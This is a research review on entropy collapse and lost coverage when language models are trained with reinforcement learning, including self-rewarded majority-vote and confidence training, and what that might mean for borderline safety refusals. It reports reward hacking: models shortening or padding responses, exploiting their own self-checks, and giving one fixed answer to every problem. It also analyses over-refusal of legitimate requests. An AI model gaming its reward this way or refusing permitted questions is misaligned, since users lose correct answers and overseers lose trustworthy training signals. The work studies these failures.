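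Entropy and accuracy could both change because the model is concentrating on answers it already tended to get right, so a good fit doesn't show that a model has to give up entropy to become more accurate. Cui and colleagues don't present the curve as universal. They note that other researchers saw different patterns with different starting models or with training data that the policy hadn't produced.

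### Clipping, reused rollouts and rounding

Clipping affects entropy because its limits are proportional to a token's probability. With ε at 0.2, a token in a correct rollout that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1. The upper limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens, whose rise would have added variety. The lower limit helps preserve variety by removing the incentive to keep lowering a token's probability.

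*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed both effects in experiments, first with random rewards and then with true ones. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the changes in entropy in those experiments must have come from the training procedure. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses an upper clipping limit of 0.28 and a lower one of 0.2 so that the probabilities of rare tokens can increase more.

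In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on how much entropy one clipped update can remove at a given position. With ε at 0.2, at least 80% of the entropy remains after each update. But the losses can compound, and ten updates that each remove the maximum would leave 11%.

How often training reuses its rollouts therefore affects how much entropy is lost. In the experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, GRPO went through each batch of rollouts twice and reduced entropy by nearly 90%. RLOO, a similar method used with only one update per batch, reduced it considerably less. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found that more updates per batch sped up the collapse. Larger groups of rollouts, which should miss fewer rare solutions, had only a minor effect on entropy. This is some evidence that selection bias isn't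 the main cause of the fall in average token entropy, although a model could still lose whole solutions that contribute little to that average.

Rounding errors are another cause of concentrated answers. Many training programs store the logarithms of token probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with little precision. To apply clipping, the program subtracts the old logarithm from the new one and exponentiates the result to get the probability ratio. Errors of equal size in either direction don't cancel after exponentiation. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 in the logarithm multiply the ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005. Real rounding errors are usually smaller but have the same upward bias, so good tokens reach the upper limit too early and bad tokens reach the lower limit too late. Both effects reduce entropy.

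Petrenko and colleagues tested a correction on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that they were training on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. Under DAPO, the model's entropy had collapsed. When they kept the logarithms at full precision and switched training to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision, entropy rose instead. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, but the researchers point out that it suggests some reported collapses were artifacts of number formats.

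Their results are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy, which is one way to read Cui and colleagues' curve. Training methods that kept entropy steady reached higher test accuracy than the versions of GRPO and DAPO they were built on. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO and FP16 completed 79% of AppWorld's standard test tasks. The benefit was smaller on competition mathematics. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already optimized the Qwen models heavily for mathematics, leaving less to discover.

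### Better single attempts, fewer solvable problems

Token entropy can fall without reducing the number of problems a model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compared trained models with their starting models on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 percentage points higher before training than after it at k = 128. In coding and visual reasoning too, trained models led at small k but fell behind their starting models at large k.

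Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@16. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 20% of the time before training, which gives a pass@1 of 0.20 and a pass@16 of 0.97. If it solves one of them 90% of the time after training and never solves the other, pass@1 rises to 0.45 but pass@16 falls to 0.50. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern on Minerva, where training increased both the number of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model almost always solved and the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, almost all the problems that a model could solve after training were ones it could already solve before.

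The researchers also tested whether the trained model's reasoning was new by measuring how likely the starting model was to have written it. The reasoning resembled the starting model's most probable responses. This supports *sharpening*, a shift of probability towards responses that were already likely, but the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. By contrast, a model trained on reasoning traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every k. The starting model's network could therefore hold a wider range of solutions than reward training had elicited.

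Falling entropy only partly explained the lost solutions. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its token entropy, the randomness in its choice of words, matched that of the starting model. Pass@k improved slightly but still lagged behind the starting model's. Increasing the rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 also helped slightly.

Training with a KL penalty at a coefficient of 0.001 gave about the same pass@1 as training without one, but a much lower pass@128. This is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. The result shows that a KL penalty doesn't always preserve coverage, but it comes from one comparison at one coefficient, so it doesn't show that KL penalties reduce coverage in general.

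Too much supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can make the outcome much worse. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports on a Qwen model that had gone through its supervised training examples 5.8 times. Between updates 50 and 200 of GRPO, the model's pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.176 and its pass@1 from 0.085 to 0.020. Its rollouts had become so similar that they increasingly failed together, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from. A DeepSeek model trained in the same way kept enough variation in its rewards to avoid this.

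### Does training have to reduce coverage?

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. A model that tries an integer-answer problem hundreds of times may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO scored higher than its starting model at every k up to 1,024.

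Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, they found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 of the hardest problems the starting model solved, and for 23 out of 25 of the hardest the trained model solved. These samples are small, and GSM8K is much easier than AIME. Guessing probably inflates the starting models' scores in mathematics, but it doesn't account for the crossing curves in their coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

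Others question whether the loss is inherent in reward training or only results from how people have done it. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained on a larger scale could eventually overtake the starting model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's capacity beyond its starting model's if it follows a curriculum. But more training of the same kind could also make the loss worse, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats the collapse as a form of overtraining.

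Petrenko and colleagues' results may help reconcile these views. They trained models on AIME problems and then on AppWorld, or in the reverse order. Models that had lost most of their entropy under GRPO did poorly in the second stage, while models that had kept it continued to learn. Longer training may therefore help only while a model still produces varied attempts. But they measured success on the new task and didn't compare pass@k with the starting model's.

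Gai and colleagues provide more direct evidence that better regularization improves coverage. They gave rarer correct solutions a higher reward, and both pass@1 and pass@k rose compared with ordinary GRPO, by as much as 6.7% on one benchmark. Ordinary GRPO therefore loses more coverage than accuracy requires. But Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the starting model at a large k, which is harder to beat than GRPO. Even a model that beats the starting model there may reason in fewer ways, as the GRPO-trained models in Lee and colleagues' experiment did.

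## What changes when the model's own majority or confidence is the reward

When a model's own answers determine its rewards, each update changes the rollouts that determine the next rewards, whereas an answer key stays the same throughout training. A model could therefore lose diversity faster under self-rewards than under external ones, which is the second link in the argument. The evidence comes from mathematics and science problems. The models trained without the answers, but the researchers could use them to check what was happening.

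### The majority-vote loop

Zuo and colleagues' method, TTRL, goes through the same four steps in every round:

1. The current model writes 64 responses to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and makes the most common one the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses and rewards those whose answers match the label.
4. GRPO updates the model, which then writes the responses for the next vote.

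The labels can improve during training. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, both the individual responses and the majority answers used as labels became more accurate.

A wrong label also does more harm as the model's answers become less varied. Suppose eight responses to a hard problem give the answers 12, 12, 12, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 15, and 15 is correct. The label is 12, so three wrong responses earn 1 and the correct one earns 0. The other four wrong responses earn 0, as they would with an answer key, so half the rewards are right. If training later brings seven of the eight responses to 12 and leaves one at 15, every reward is wrong.

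The majority answer is often wrong on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, the majority answer from 64 responses was less accurate than a single response on most hard science problems. Wang and colleagues note that the field still has no formal framework for determining when majority-vote labels are reliable.

### Why one answer takes over

He and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, majority-vote training on a problem makes the model give its initial majority answer every time. The proof starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β). Let p be the total probability of the responses that give the majority answer. These earn 1 and the others earn 0, so after one idealized round

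p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The next round starts from the new policy and applies the same formula. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40 and the right answer with probability 0.35, and β is 1. In the first round, the wrong answer's weight becomes 0.40 × 2.718, or 1.087. The other answers keep their combined weight of 0.60, so the wrong answer's new probability is 1.087/1.687, or 0.64.

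| | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After round 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| After round 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| After round 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The wrong answer's lead has grown from 0.05 to 0.89. With an answer key, the same arithmetic would have raised the right answer from 0.35 to 0.92. Both rewards concentrate the model's answers by about the same amount here, but the majority vote does so on the wrong answer.

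Real updates move only part of the way towards the best policy, so convergence takes many more rounds. The theorem assumes that each update closes a meaningful share of the gap and uses the current policy as the reference. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model, the wrong answer's probability would stop at 0.64 in this example. But a fixed reference matters only when β is large. At a β of 0.005, which He and colleagues tried, the factor e^(1/β) is e^200, so almost all the probability could still move to one answer.

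The other assumption, that the same answer wins every vote, is doubtful when two answers are close in probability and the sample is small. In the example above, if the remaining answers were too scattered to win, the right answer would beat the wrong one in about 36% of first votes with 8 rollouts, but in only about 3% with 1,024. He et al. used 8 rollouts in most of their training runs and 1,024 when they tested the theorem. In ordinary training, chance may therefore determine which of two close answers takes over.

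In that test, a model trained on each of four mathematics problems for 50 steps. The majority answer never changed, but its share of the rollouts rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves, separately, that training makes the model converge on the answer it already favors, whether that answer is right or wrong.

The theorem describes a loss of diversity in answers but not in the reasoning behind them. In the idealized limit, responses that lead to the winning answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, so several methods could survive. In practice, small samples of rollouts can make the model lose some of those methods too, as they do when an answer key sets the reward.

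### Gains that sharpening doesn't explain

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, which measures confidence rather than agreement. On 22 of the problems, training only made the model more confident in the answer it had favored at the start, whether right or wrong. On two others, the model switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and on the remaining problem it switched from right to wrong.

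Majority-vote training can make a model much more accurate than the majority answers it started with. On a set of competition problems, the majority of 1,024 responses from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was right 50.8% of the time. After TTRL, a single response was right 68.1% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. If training only made a model more likely to give its original majority answer to each problem, its accuracy could not exceed that of those original answers.

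Training on one problem must therefore affect a model's answers to others. He et al. observed this directly when they trained a model on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to those problems, but its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang et al., 2025) attributes early gains to learning the right output format and later losses to the suppression of high-entropy words that link steps of reasoning. He et al. object that entropy can't be the full explanation, because the starting models with the highest entropy often had the least accurate rewards and collapsed soonest.

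### Early gains and later collapse

The best evidence on the second link comes from a comparison that varied only the source of the labels. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the model's own majority votes as labels and once with the true answers. At first, training on majority votes produced equal or better scores on three competition benchmarks. Later, the model's answers became more consistent with each other while its accuracy fell. Token entropy also dropped faster than it did in training on the true answers.

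Cui and colleagues' formula for entropy suggests why. In the handshake example, the rarer answer is right, so training on the answer key raises entropy. Training on the majority vote reverses every advantage and so lowers it. Whenever there are only two possible answers, the majority vote lowers entropy if the likelier answer wins, while the answer key raises it if the rarer answer is right. This argument applies to final answers, but He and colleagues measured uncertainty over all tokens, so it can explain only part of their result.

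*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rise and fall with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, trained on three sets of problems and tested on competitions outside the training data. On two of the sets, training with majority voting matched the best accuracy of training with true answers. On the third, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the run with true answers kept improving. The self-rewarded model's peak was about 75% of the final accuracy of the run with true answers. Training on one of the first two sets also led to collapse when the model went through it more than twice.

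Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, at a point chosen with a small set of labeled problems. This could preserve most of the gains, but it requires some of the outside supervision that self-rewarding was meant to replace.

He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by changing the training settings:

- **Updates per batch:** splitting a batch into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates used rewards from an outdated version of the model. A single update per batch was the most stable choice.
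- **Rollouts per problem:** 32 rollouts led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 within 220, while 8 or fewer lasted for the whole pass through the data. Larger votes are more reliable, but they also strengthen the push towards the majority.
- **KL penalty:** a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training less steady.
- **Temperature:** a value of 1.0 gave the best balance. Lower values sharpened the model too quickly, and a higher value kept it stable for longer but lowered its peak accuracy.

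He et al. then combined the most stable settings, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that the collapse may be a fundamental limit of such rewards rather than an engineering problem.

The starting model made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout its run. Larger models weren't safer, since Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B. Most of these runs lasted for one pass through the data, so a model that remained stable might have failed later, but the results don't show that every model must collapse.

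Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote rewards also gained more from training with true answers. A short self-rewarded run could therefore help developers choose a starting model for externally rewarded training.

### How confidence rewards fail

Confidence rewards don't require a vote, but each can reward something other than good reasoning. He et al. compared four confidence rewards against majority voting, using the same model and training problems throughout and tuning each method separately.

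| Reward | What earns a high reward | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Responses became repetitive |
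| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens in the response | Responses became repetitive |

The probability reward favors short responses because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token response has a probability of 0.36, while a 100-token response has a probability of 0.006. The model can therefore get a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning steps.

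Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but rewards padding. Suppose a 50-token response has an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 150 tokens of repetition, each almost perfectly predictable, the average falls to about 0.125. The reward rises although the response contains no new reasoning.

Self-certainty was the most robust of the confidence rewards. In further tests, it stayed stable when the researchers changed the number of rollouts or the number of updates per batch, but it improved accuracy less than the others. This fits poorly with He and colleagues' broader claim that all such methods eventually fail. Their general argument about sharpening doesn't fully cover self-certainty either, because a response can score high on self-certainty without being among the model's most probable.

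Self-checking did better in a task where checking is easy. He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was valid. After about 200 steps, these judgments became less accurate as the model found ways to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the solutions kept improving. The smaller starting model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both. The model can apply a simple test to a Countdown solution, but not to a disputed safety judgment.

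### Small training sets

Collapse depended strongly on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, all the 32-problem runs avoided collapse and all the 512-problem runs collapsed.

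This suits test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer. When He and colleagues trained on 40 AMC problems, accuracy on those problems rose and stayed up, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. Zuo and colleagues' method raised AIME accuracy from 7.9% to 24.0% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 4.6% to 10.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but Mistral-Nemo's score fell from 0.8% to zero. They also found that training a mathematics model on one benchmark raised its accuracy on the others.

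Accuracy on new problems can improve even when the training labels are wrong. He et al. picked 32 training problems for which the starting model's majority answer was almost always incorrect. After 100 steps, none of the majority votes produced a correct label and the model was settling on its wrong answers, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC problems still rose. Better scores on new problems are therefore not evidence that the model has learned the right answers to its training problems.

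He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice as large. In these experiments, "stable" means that accuracy held up. The votes on the 32 problems still became almost unanimous, so the model's answers to them became less varied.

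### Fewer correct alternatives

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, measured this loss with pass@16. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on either the training problems of MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) or the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The table also includes two of the confidence rewards described above. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@16, in percent.

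| Reward and training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 34.4 / 85.6 |
| Majority vote, MATH | 12.1 / 23.2 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 36.5 / 81.4 |
| Majority vote, AIME 2024 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 35.1 / 73.5 |
| Token-level entropy, MATH | 12.5 / 31.3 | 10.5 / 30.8 | 36.8 / 82.6 |
| Trajectory-level entropy, MATH | 10.6 / 31.4 | 7.1 / 28.8 | 34.5 / 86.2 |

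After majority-vote training on MATH, the model was slightly more likely to solve an AIME 2024 problem in one attempt (pass@1), but much less likely to solve it within 16 (pass@16). After training on the AIME problems themselves, pass@1 and pass@16 were both 16.7%, which is possible only if the model solved 5 of the 30 problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25. Before training, it could solve about 10 of the 30 within 16 attempts.

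The loss also appeared on new problems. Training on AIME 2024 lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 18.5% and also lowered pass@1. This qualifies the favorable results for small training sets, which mostly measure single-attempt accuracy. The drop on GPQA is harder to interpret because its questions are multiple-choice, so a lower pass@16 may partly reflect less guessing.

The confidence rewards reduced this model's coverage much less than majority voting did. On AIME 2024, they lowered pass@16 by about 1 point, compared with 9 for majority voting. In He and colleagues' experiments, however, the entropy rewards failed sooner than majority voting. The two studies used different models, training problems and settings, so neither shows which kind of reward is safer in general.

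Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one response was right when the majority was wrong. During majority-vote training on 500 MATH problems, this rate fell from 46.6% to 34.4%. Part of the drop could be because the model may have corrected its majority on easier problems, leaving harder ones in the count. But the rate hardly changed with EVOL-RL, their method for preserving variety, which suggests that a change in the mix of problems isn't the main cause. Without correct minority answers, later votes have little chance of overturning the error.

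Larger models did better. After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base lost less than 2 points of pass@16 on AIME 2024 and gained 5 on AIME 2025. When a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on AIME 2024, its pass@16 on that benchmark rose from 80.8% to 86.2%. That run lasted only 30 steps, so it may have ended before any decline. The 35-billion-parameter model was also right more than half the time before training, which would have made its majority votes more reliable.

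These results support the first link for self-rewarded training in mathematics, at least for smaller models. They don't settle the second link, because Yue and colleagues found that training with true answers can also reduce pass@k. The comparison by He and colleagues is more directly relevant to the second link, but they measured token entropy rather than the number of correct alternatives.

### One answer for every problem

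In the most severe collapses, the model gives the same answer to unrelated problems. Shafayat and colleagues' model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Token entropy was very high, so a researcher who monitored only that would have missed the collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives another example, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All the rollouts agreed on the final answer, so they earned the full reward.

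The theorem from He and colleagues doesn't predict that a model will come to give the same answer to every prompt, since under it the model converges on its initial majority answer to each problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every prompt earns the maximum reward. But a different unanimous answer to each prompt would earn it too, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the answers become the same.

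Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on parameters that affect many problems at once. In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, A and B. The model's preference for A on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λv

z_i is a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of A. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. u_i affects only problem i, while v affects every problem, and λ is the strength of this coupling. In a language model, v might represent a preference for a certain format or number.

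With three votes per problem, training pushes a problem's logit by an average of

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose half the problems lean towards A and half towards B, each with a probability of 0.62 for the favored answer. Their logits are 0.5 and −0.5, and their pushes on v cancel out. A small random change in v then adds 0.1 to every logit. The problems that lean towards A now push v towards A by 0.067, while those that lean towards B push back by 0.047. The net push is towards A, so v moves further that way and the imbalance grows.

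This feedback lasts only while the model is undecided on the problems. Once the favored answer to a problem has a probability above 0.79, further confidence weakens that problem's influence on training, and training works against a shared change. The outcome depends on whether the model becomes confident in the separate answers to each problem before the shared preference overrides them. Adding problems slows the growth of confidence on each one, because each gets a smaller share of the training, but it doesn't slow the growth of the shared preference, because every problem contributes to v.

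The number of problems at which the shared preference wins is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

where a is the size of the initial logits, δ is the size of the initial imbalance, or seed, and F* is the largest possible push, 0.096. With a coupling of 0.2, an initial logit of 0.5 and a seed of 0.01, F(a) is 0.0576 and the logarithm of F*/F(a) is 0.514. The critical number is then 4.61 / (0.04 × 0.514), or about 224. Halving the coupling would quadruple it to nearly 900.

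This estimate is rough. Solving the simplified model's equations without random noise gives a threshold of about 175 problems, while simulations with random votes at the same coupling give about 100. He and colleagues found a threshold between 128 and 512, but the similarity means little because nobody has measured the coupling in their model.

Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The model had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. It trained first on true answers, then on majority votes alone. In one version, Ding designed the output so that no shared change could push all the answers the same way, and none of the 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared preference back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. Because the experiment removed the shared preference and then restored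 it, this is good evidence that such a preference can cause collapse in a network.

Predicting which networks will collapse was much harder. Ding's main predictor, which used measurements from before the self-rewarded training, was right about whether most runs would collapse in 71% of the tested conditions. Always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The theory predicted almost no risk of collapse for one network because it was so confident at the start, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Training had changed how strongly some of the networks' problems affected one another, but the change in this network was too small to explain the error.

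The theory also seems to conflict with one of He and colleagues' findings. In Ding's simulations, increasing the votes from 3 to 16 raised the critical number from about 550 problems to 1,557, so larger votes made collapse less likely. He and colleagues found that larger votes made collapse happen sooner. Ding's figures concern whether a model collapses at all, while He and colleagues measured how quickly it collapsed, but a full explanation would have to account for both results.

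Learning to be confident on one problem can also make the model more confident in its existing answers to others, which works against the shared preference. When this effect is strong enough in Ding's model, adding problems no longer causes collapse. Ding did not test any of this on a pretrained language model, so the theory is only a plausible explanation of the collapses that He and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues observed.

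All of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, so applying their results to safety is an inference. A model can refuse any request, whereas 0 is the wrong answer to most mathematics problems. A shared preference for refusing might therefore spread easily, especially to borderline requests on which the model is undecided. But a safety-trained model may already be confident about many requests, and in Ding's simplified model, confident answers resist a shared push.

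## How losing alternatives could spoil a hard safety judgment

The third link, from narrower outputs to worse safety judgments, needs a mechanism. There are four plausible ones:

- When a model's first impression of a request is wrong, it no longer produces the other answers that might have outvoted it.
- Asking the model several times adds little, because its answers tend to be wrong together.
- A reasoning trace has fewer points at which it could change course.
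- The model becomes as confident about borderline cases as about clear ones.

### When the first impression is wrong

Suppose the bare question about sleeping tablets deserves an answer, but a model refuses it 60% of the time. A majority vote over five responses would be right only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single response. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* calls this effect *backfire*. Variety still has some value here, because two users in five get a useful answer, whereas none would if training made the model refuse every time.

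If the model had refused only 40% of the time, the same kind of narrowing would have raised the share of good responses from 60% to 100%. Narrowing to the most common verdict therefore does harm only where that verdict is wrong, and average accuracy can rise even as the model does worse on those cases.

Self-rewarded training makes such errors hard to undo. If only one response in eight is good, an answer key can still reward it, but a majority vote penalizes it. In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that majority-vote training left fewer correct minority answers that could win later votes. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this training as a race between the leading answers.

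Safety-trained models can give different verdicts on the same request, so they have alternatives to lose. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one kind of verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer). One request for harmful instructions received 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. A model that settled on its most common verdict, a partial answer, would never refuse that request.

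### Five votes or one

Suppose five judgments are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

0.7⁵ + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 10(0.7³)(0.3²) = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the five judgments are always identical, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judgment.

Most real cases fall in between. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

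effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors. Working out the majority's accuracy takes a fuller model. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, uses one in which the chance of a right answer varies from question to question. Applied to five votes, it gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Effective votes | Majority is right |
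|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Repeated answers from one model can be close to the last row of the table. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which made 30 answers equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. For two different models the correlation was 0.59, so by the same formula answers from 30 different models would be equivalent to only 1.7. The errors coincided because a model's average answer to a question was itself wrong, while the random variation around that average was almost uncorrelated.

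Narrowing can leave a model with nothing to gain from majority voting. Voting helps a model that is right 70% of the time on every request, but not one that is always right on 70% of requests and always wrong on the rest. Majority-vote training could also remove the gain by making the first model right every time, since it teaches the model the result of the vote. So a model that no longer gains from voting hasn't necessarily become less accurate.

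On safety questions, the benefit of voting depends on how much the answers vary. *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about law and safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 80.5% correctly in one attempt and got at least one of five attempts right on 81.7%, so voting could help only slightly. GPT-4o answered 80.3% correctly in one attempt, but got at least one of five right on 87.6% and at least three of five right on 82.8%.

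Two other studies found little benefit from combining repeated samples. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that voting over repeated samples changed results on radiology questions by less than 1 percentage point. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of simulated voters, and using five runs instead of one did not measurably reduce errors for the worst-represented group. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that when language models graded text, the majority of three runs agreed with human judgments better than a single run did. These studies show when voting helps, but none compared the same model before and after its outputs narrowed.

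### Forks in a reasoning trace

After a statement that an overdose can be fatal, a trace about the tablet question might continue with "so" and a refusal, or with "however" and the case of a patient who has lost the packaging. If training makes "so" almost certain, the trace may never include that case.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for such points in more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.67, roughly the entropy of an even choice between two words. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose". The researchers call high-entropy tokens *forking tokens*. Lowering the sampling temperature only at these tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others.

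They then trained models with DAPO, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each update. Qwen3-32B scored 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.6% when trained on every token. Qwen3-8B scored about the same either way, and did much worse when trained on only the other 80%.

Most of the forks remained after this training. In a 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the positions in the top fifth for entropy were the same before and after. This overlap depends only on how the positions rank, so it could stay high even if entropy fell everywhere, but the most uncertain positions also tended to gain entropy. DAPO's higher upper clipping limit makes this outcome more likely, and a method that lets entropy collapse might not preserve the forks.

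*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choices at these points matter. It compared models with their reward-trained versions on mathematics problems, with each model always choosing its most likely token. The two versions preferred different tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the starting model was uncertain. When the researchers replaced the starting model's choices at those positions with the trained model's, accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. The design almost guarantees this, because the replacements make the text identical to the trained model's.

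In a second, more informative test, the researchers replaced the starting model's choices with the trained model's only where the starting model's entropy was above 1.2. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one of four pairs and substantially improved on the starting model in the other three, while random replacements didn't help.

Other work questions whether high entropy marks a real fork. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate uncertainty about connecting words and formatting from uncertainty about content. Connecting words and formatting accounted for up to 41% of high-entropy positions, and the analysis implies that total entropy can fall while the model explores just as much content. Connecting words can still matter, because in one model they carried information about the next content word. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026)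 found that accuracy depended on where a trace branched, but the most common forks it found were mathematical symbols. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on what high entropy marks.

### Safety verdicts that settle early

All of those tests used mathematics. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied the reasoning of four models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that models might wrongly refuse. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether each model would refuse, using the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%.

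The researchers also cut traces short and sampled eight final responses from each shortened trace. They measured how much the verdicts varied with

4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the verdicts agree. After only 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, about the level of a 95–5 split.

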